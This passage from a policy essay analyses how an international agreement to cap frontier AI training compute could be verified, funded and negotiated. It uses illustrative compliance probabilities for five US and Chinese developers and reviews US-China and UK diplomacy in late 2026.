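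Political objections may prevent adoption before technical problems do. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are so alike that verification would intrude on military and economic secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies to enforce standards that make military systems visibly different from civilian ones. Their objection applies most strongly to rules about how armies use AI. A method that reveals only an operation count would expose much less, but it would still have to cover military data centres. If states exempt those, they will be the obvious place to break the cap. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors can visit without seeing it.

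Countries can start with a partial verification system. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building one early, with the legal powers and precedents to close its gaps quickly if political will appears. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests practising on export controls, where the United States already wants to know where its chips are, who has them and what they are doing. That would test the equipment but not the politics, because an exporter can make checks a condition of sale, while two rivals would each have to accept the other's checks. *How to Catch a GPU* leaves open how the United States and China would do that.

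### The power of a sole supplier

A supplier that succeeds alone could keep the method secret, charge heavily for it or use it against others. Secrecy is mainly a danger with surveillance methods. A state that found a better way to spot hidden data centres might tell nobody, so that its rivals could not learn to evade it. But it would gain little by hiding the design of a device it wanted a rival to install, because the rival would insist on examining it.

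In the three-lab example, prompt detection of cheating would save A and B about 3.45 in payments to C. The sole supplier of a monitoring system could charge them nearly all of that. They would still get the safety they wanted but be hardly better off than without the system. A second supplier would bring the price down, which is another argument for parallel attempts. Governments could also pay for the work in advance on condition that the inventor publishes the design.

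The worst case is a device that gives its maker control. Some proposals would let an authority switch off chips remotely if their owner broke the rules. Ansari expects many states to find this unacceptable, because whoever held the switch could use it in an unrelated dispute. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. Another safeguard is to use devices that can only observe and to leave punishment to governments.

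In work on global public goods, Barrett argues that countries still need to agree on what to do and who pays, even when a single best effort is enough. Amodo says that developers of verification tools need guidance from companies and governments on which claims matter most. For example, a tool that shows that chips are running a model for customers rather than training one doesn't show which model they are running. Without guidance, the best-funded group could spend years learning to verify the wrong claim. An all-purpose system would avoid that mistake, but it would have to record far more, and states might be less willing to let it into their data centres.

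Sharing the cost can also build trust. The United States could probably afford to develop a system alone, but China might then suspect that the system contained a hidden function. If each country paid its own engineers to work on a common design, both would understand how it works. Shih, Song and colleagues, who include researchers from China and the West, discuss how to develop verification methods that both countries could trust.

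### Has formal verification come closer?

Formal verification, which Blomquist and colleagues give as an example of a best-shot good, means proving mathematically that a system meets an exact requirement. Despite its name, it isn't a way to check compliance with a treaty. If a computer can check the proof, the result is about as close to a pure best-shot good as possible, because one proof serves everybody and a rival can check it without trusting its author.

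Writing such proofs used to take experts so long that it was rarely practical for large systems. AI can now write very long machine-checked proofs of difficult theorems, so this obstacle is shrinking quickly. But somebody still has to say precisely what the proof should establish. Mathematicians can state a famous conjecture exactly in a line or two, but nobody can yet do the same for "this model will never help anyone build a biological weapon", because that depends on biology, on what the user already knows and on what happens after the conversation. A proof about the physical world also depends on how well its assumptions describe that world, and using AI to write longer proofs doesn't make those assumptions more accurate.

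Formal verification is therefore closer to being practical for parts with exact requirements, but much less so for whole AI systems. A network tap is a good candidate, since it only has to produce the right code for the data it receives and send nothing else. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* advises each party to distrust software unless it was developed domestically or can be formally verified. If AI makes these proofs easy to produce, China could run American monitoring software, and vice versa.

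However, a proof about a chip's design doesn't show that the installed chip matches it. Baker and colleagues list checking this as an open problem. Engineers would scan the chip's physical layout and compare it with the published plans. Until they can do this, a rival could accept every line of the proof and still have good reason to distrust the device.

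## Combining the remedies in one agreement: a worked example

Suppose that only five developers, three American and two Chinese, can train a model above an agreed compute limit. Their governments negotiate an agreement in which everyone contributes to shared safety research, nobody trains above the limit, and engineers try to invent a verification system that all five will install. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured how likely a developer is to keep such an agreement.

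### The chance that everyone complies

Verification raises each developer's chance of keeping to the limit throughout the agreement from 0.80 to 0.97. Three groups independently try to build the system, each with a 0.20 chance of success, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.49.

If verification works, the chance that all five comply is 0.97⁵, or 0.86. If it doesn't, the chance is 0.80⁵, or 0.33. Weighting each result by its likelihood gives the overall chance of full compliance:

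0.49 × 0.86 + 0.51 × 0.33 ≈ 0.59

If the governments have money left, they could pay for two more attempts to build a verification system. The chance of getting one that works would then rise to 0.67, and the chance of full compliance to about 0.68. Or they could spend the money on convincing the developers that the danger is real, so that each would have a 0.85 chance of complying even if nobody could check. The chance of full compliance would then be about 0.65.

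Persuasion achieves less because it matters only in the 51% of cases where verification fails. In those cases it raises the chance of full compliance from 0.33 to 0.44, which adds about 0.06 overall. The extra attempts make verification succeed in another 18% of cases, raising the chance of full compliance in those cases from 0.33 to 0.86, which adds about 0.10 overall. To do as well, persuasion would have to raise each party's chance of complying without verification to about 0.88. Doing both raises the overall chance of full compliance to 0.72, a little less than the sum of the two gains would give, because better verification leaves fewer cases in which persuasion matters.

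This ranking is fragile. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Original agreement | Two more attempts | Unverified compliance up by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Each attempt has a 10% chance of success | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| All attempts rely on the same chip feature | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Verification raises compliance only to 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
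| Coarse checks already raise compliance to 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Each developer has a 95% chance of agreeing to install the system | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| One breach is tolerable | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The third row uses the previous section's odds for groups that share a chip feature. Extra attempts add little in that case because they can all fail together. The sixth row assumes that a single refusal leaves everyone without verification. The last row matters to anyone who thinks, as Gan's model suggests, that one defector is much less dangerous than an open race.

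The fifth row is the most useful for a negotiator. Inspectors can already count chips and read power meters. If that were enough to raise each developer's compliance to 0.90, the chance of full compliance would be 0.59 without any new invention, the same as in the original agreement. Attempts to invent a better system could then raise that chance further.

The table compares only benefits. If persuasion costs a tenth as much as two engineering projects, it could be the better choice even in the first row.

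### When developers defect together

The five developers would probably not decide independently. If the American government withdrew from the agreement, all three American developers would be free of the limit on the same day.

| How defections are related | Original agreement | Two more attempts | Unverified compliance up to 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Each country's developers act together | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
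| All five act together | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Each developer fails in different circumstances | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Two more attempts are still the better option in every row, but when developers act together the advantage shrinks from about four percentage points to one or less. With so small an advantage, the choice should depend on cost. When each country's developers act together, the agreement effectively depends on two decisions, so it makes sense to concentrate any persuasion on the two governments.

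A war could also end the agreement, regardless of what the inspectors reported. A 10% chance of that, in addition to the other risks, would reduce every figure in both tables by a tenth without changing the rankings.

### Where research comes in

These calculations leave out shared research because the limit can hold without it. Research reduces the danger that remains. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if everyone complies and 50% if anyone doesn't. With a 0.59 chance of full compliance, the overall risk is about 26.5%. Research that cuts the danger by a tenth in both cases would lower the overall risk to 23.9%. Two more attempts at verification would lower it to 22.6%, so research would have to cut the danger by about 15% to match them.

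Suppose that one of five developers contributing equally to research stops paying, and a fifth of the research's benefit disappears. The overall risk rises by about half a percentage point. If the same developer breaks the limit while the other four comply, the risk rises from 9% to 45%. It would be a mistake for the agreement to treat these two failures alike, for instance by letting every duty lapse when someone misses a research payment.

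### Who has to do what

The example counts only the five developers, but other actors influence whether they comply. The next table uses the earlier procedure to sort five kinds of actor. "Indispensable" means the stage fails without that actor, "replaceable" means somebody else could do its part, and "unnecessary" means the stage doesn't need it.

| Actor | Shared research | Keeping to the limit | Inventing verification | Installing verification |
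|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratories | Replaceable, except for access to their own models | Indispensable | Replaceable | Indispensable |
| The United States and China | Replaceable | Indispensable | Replaceable | Indispensable |
| Chip-producing states | Replaceable | Indispensable for keeping newcomers out | Replaceable | Indispensable if the method is built into chips |
| Middle powers | Replaceable | Unnecessary, unless they host large data centres | Replaceable, but well placed | Unnecessary, unless they host large data centres |
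| States without frontier AI | Unnecessary | Unnecessary, unless they host large data centres | Unnecessary | Unnecessary, unless they host large data centres |

The limit needs the cooperation of both the laboratories and the two governments. A laboratory can break the limit in secret even if its government supports it, and a government can release its laboratories from the limit or run a military project that exceeds it.

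The entry for chip-producing states depends on the supply chain. If several countries can do the same step in making an advanced chip, all of them have to refuse a buyer, but if only one country makes an essential machine, its refusal is enough. Denying chips to a sixth developer therefore requires only that all the countries supplying one essential input refuse, and there may be far fewer of them than in the whole industry.

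Middle powers such as Britain matter most for invention. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that countries with advanced AI but no part in the main rivalry could act as "safety entrepreneurs", though they add that the most advanced countries are all competing strategically at present. China and the United States might each accept a British verification device more readily than one made by the other. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has pitched Britain for a similar role in diplomacy, as an honest broker for a global deal, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026).

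States without frontier AI have one potentially important duty, which is to refuse to host data centres for anyone evading the limit. Even a state that had never considered AI policy could become the weakest link by accepting such a project. This risk is a good reason to invite every state to join, but it doesn't justify waiting until they all have.

### What can start now

A single laboratory, foundation or government can start funding research or trying to build a verification system now, and a single laboratory can open its models to outside evaluators. These steps don't require a treaty and would still have some value if no treaty were signed.

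The limit is different because a developer that stops alone falls behind. The agreement could therefore delay the limit until all five have signed and the coarse checks are in place. The full system would also have to be installed everywhere at about the same time, since no government will want to be the only one with a rival's equipment in its data centres.

Blomquist and colleagues describe a more gradual route, in which rules start locally and spread. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant first led to safety improvements in the United States and eventually contributed to international standards. Aviation and food safety developed similarly. This route suits safety tests and incident reporting, where a country benefits from its own rules even if nobody copies them. It is much less useful for the limit, because a limit in one country may only move the lead to another. It also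 relies on learning from accidents that a country can survive, and Blomquist and colleagues warn that adding safety measures after deployment will probably be much harder.

Some voluntary policies already depend on what rivals do. Mengesha cites a proposal by Anthropic under which a developer could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without those safeguards. This keeps the careful developer from falling behind, but a single careless rival can then weaken everyone's safeguards. A joint limit would at least make the careless developer's decision part of the negotiation.

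### Who can hold out for payment

An actor can demand payment for joining only if the others need it to join. Suppose the agreement is worth 10 to each of the five developers. If one refuses to sign, the other four lose 40 in total, so the one refusing could in principle demand almost that much. If a second developer does the same, the remaining three have only 30 to offer, and the negotiation may fail even though everyone would gain from the agreement. A contributor to research has much less bargaining power, because the others lose only its share and can replace it.

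The most likely holdouts are the leading developer, which gives up the most, and the developer least concerned about the danger. Chip producers could also ask for compensation for lost sales. In September 2026 President Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, as ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. His reluctance could be a bargaining position or a plain refusal, and the other side can't easily tell which.

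Agreeing on a payment formula before discussing individual cases would help, because then nobody could get a larger payment by signing last. Mengesha argues that developers will resist costly rules unless the rules seem fair, have a technical justification and apply consistently to competitors. A fixed formula would be more likely to meet those conditions than five private deals. Mengesha also proposes bonds that an actor would forfeit if it failed to do what it had promised in an emergency. Bonds could make signatories more reliable but can't get a holdout to sign.

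Bargaining power is a bad guide to fairness, though. A poor country with no AI industry has no veto over the limit, yet it would share the harm if the agreement failed. It could also lose if the agreement succeeded, because the limit might delay better medical or farming tools. Climate negotiators faced a similar complaint from developing countries and adopted the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which every country has a duty but some owe more. Blomquist and colleagues think that a promise of future abundance from AI won't answer such concerns. The five developers could offer cheap access to the models they are still allowed to train, which would cost them less than it would be worth to the recipients.

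### Does a shared good dilute the duty of leading developers?

Blomquist and colleagues worry about the whole public-goods approach. People often say, reasonably, that safety is the responsibility of the leading AI companies and the states that host them. If safety becomes a global public good, it may start to look like everybody's job. An equal split among 193 countries would give each about half of one per cent of the duty, and those companies and host states could shift responsibility onto everyone else.

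International proposals sometimes invite this reading. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025) calls for a system centred on the United Nations because AI risks cross borders and no nation can escape them. All nations are exposed to the harm, but far fewer can cause it. To its credit, the report also calls for clear rights and responsibilities within that system.

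Sorting the agreement by stage restores most of the lost responsibility. The duty to keep to the limit doesn't shrink as more countries sign, because each of the five developers can still break it alone. If one of them became certain to comply, the chance of full compliance would rise from 0.59 to 0.64, while a promise by a country with no large data centres wouldn't change it. A leading developer therefore can't excuse a breach by saying that 190 other parties had also promised to keep AI safe.

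The reply is weaker for research, where the sorting implies that a leading laboratory is mostly replaceable. Each laboratory could use that as an excuse to leave the work to others. A duty to contribute has to rest on something else, such as the fact that the laboratories create the danger and profit from the models. Mengesha gives them particular responsibility because they build and operate the systems. However, Blomquist and colleagues note that companies may invest less in safety research if they have to share whatever it produces.

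The agreement should also assign these duties before an emergency. Mengesha points out that American infrastructure policy names a lead agency for each sector in advance, so nobody has to argue during a crisis about who will convene a meeting.

### Diplomacy in late 2026

Governments have started work on some of these stages. At a summit in Washington in September, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, and both governments confirmed the agreement, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The channel is for the stage of verification after an alarm, when the parties have to tell an accident from a violation. It can't replace the alarm, since each side passes on only what it chooses to.

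It is also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose, as Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Mengesha describes two precedents that could help. International health rules require governments to report certain outbreaks within a set time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has standard terms for classifying nuclear incidents.

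The two countries also agreed to hold regular talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected them to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. This is shared research, and it can begin with whatever each side is willing to show. But the talks include no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

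Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Just before the meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. Those restrictions are the nearest thing to a compute limit between the two countries, but the United States imposes them on China. Negotiators had already kept chip controls out of September's talks on incident alerts, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

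Bessent said the leaders also agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is mutual restraint between two actors. If each had a 0.80 chance of keeping its word, the chance that both would is 0.64. Verification could raise that chance, but Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how the promise will work in practice.

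Britain is trying a broader approach. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. In *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, the Prime Minister's Office (2026) lists four guardrails for different stages.

| Proposed guardrail | Stage | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can notice when it goes wrong and step in | Shared research, then adoption | Better methods, and developers that use them |
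| Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly | Verification, by self-reporting | Every leading developer |
| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | Verification, by outside inspection | Access to every leading developer |
| AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Sharing benefits and restricting use | Every holder of a dangerous model |

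None of the four limits compute. The third comes closest to helping with a limit, because experts who can enter a laboratory to check its risk management could later check its training runs. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Choosing a standard is a coordination problem, so the Compact might make progress on standards first. Burnham is also offering the institute's expertise to other countries, which could help those that are willing to check their developers but don't know how.

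The first guardrail is the hardest to deliver because governments can't achieve it just by signing. The institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Until researchers find better methods, a government keeping this promise might have to stop its developers from training models it can't yet control, which would require the limit that the Compact leaves out.
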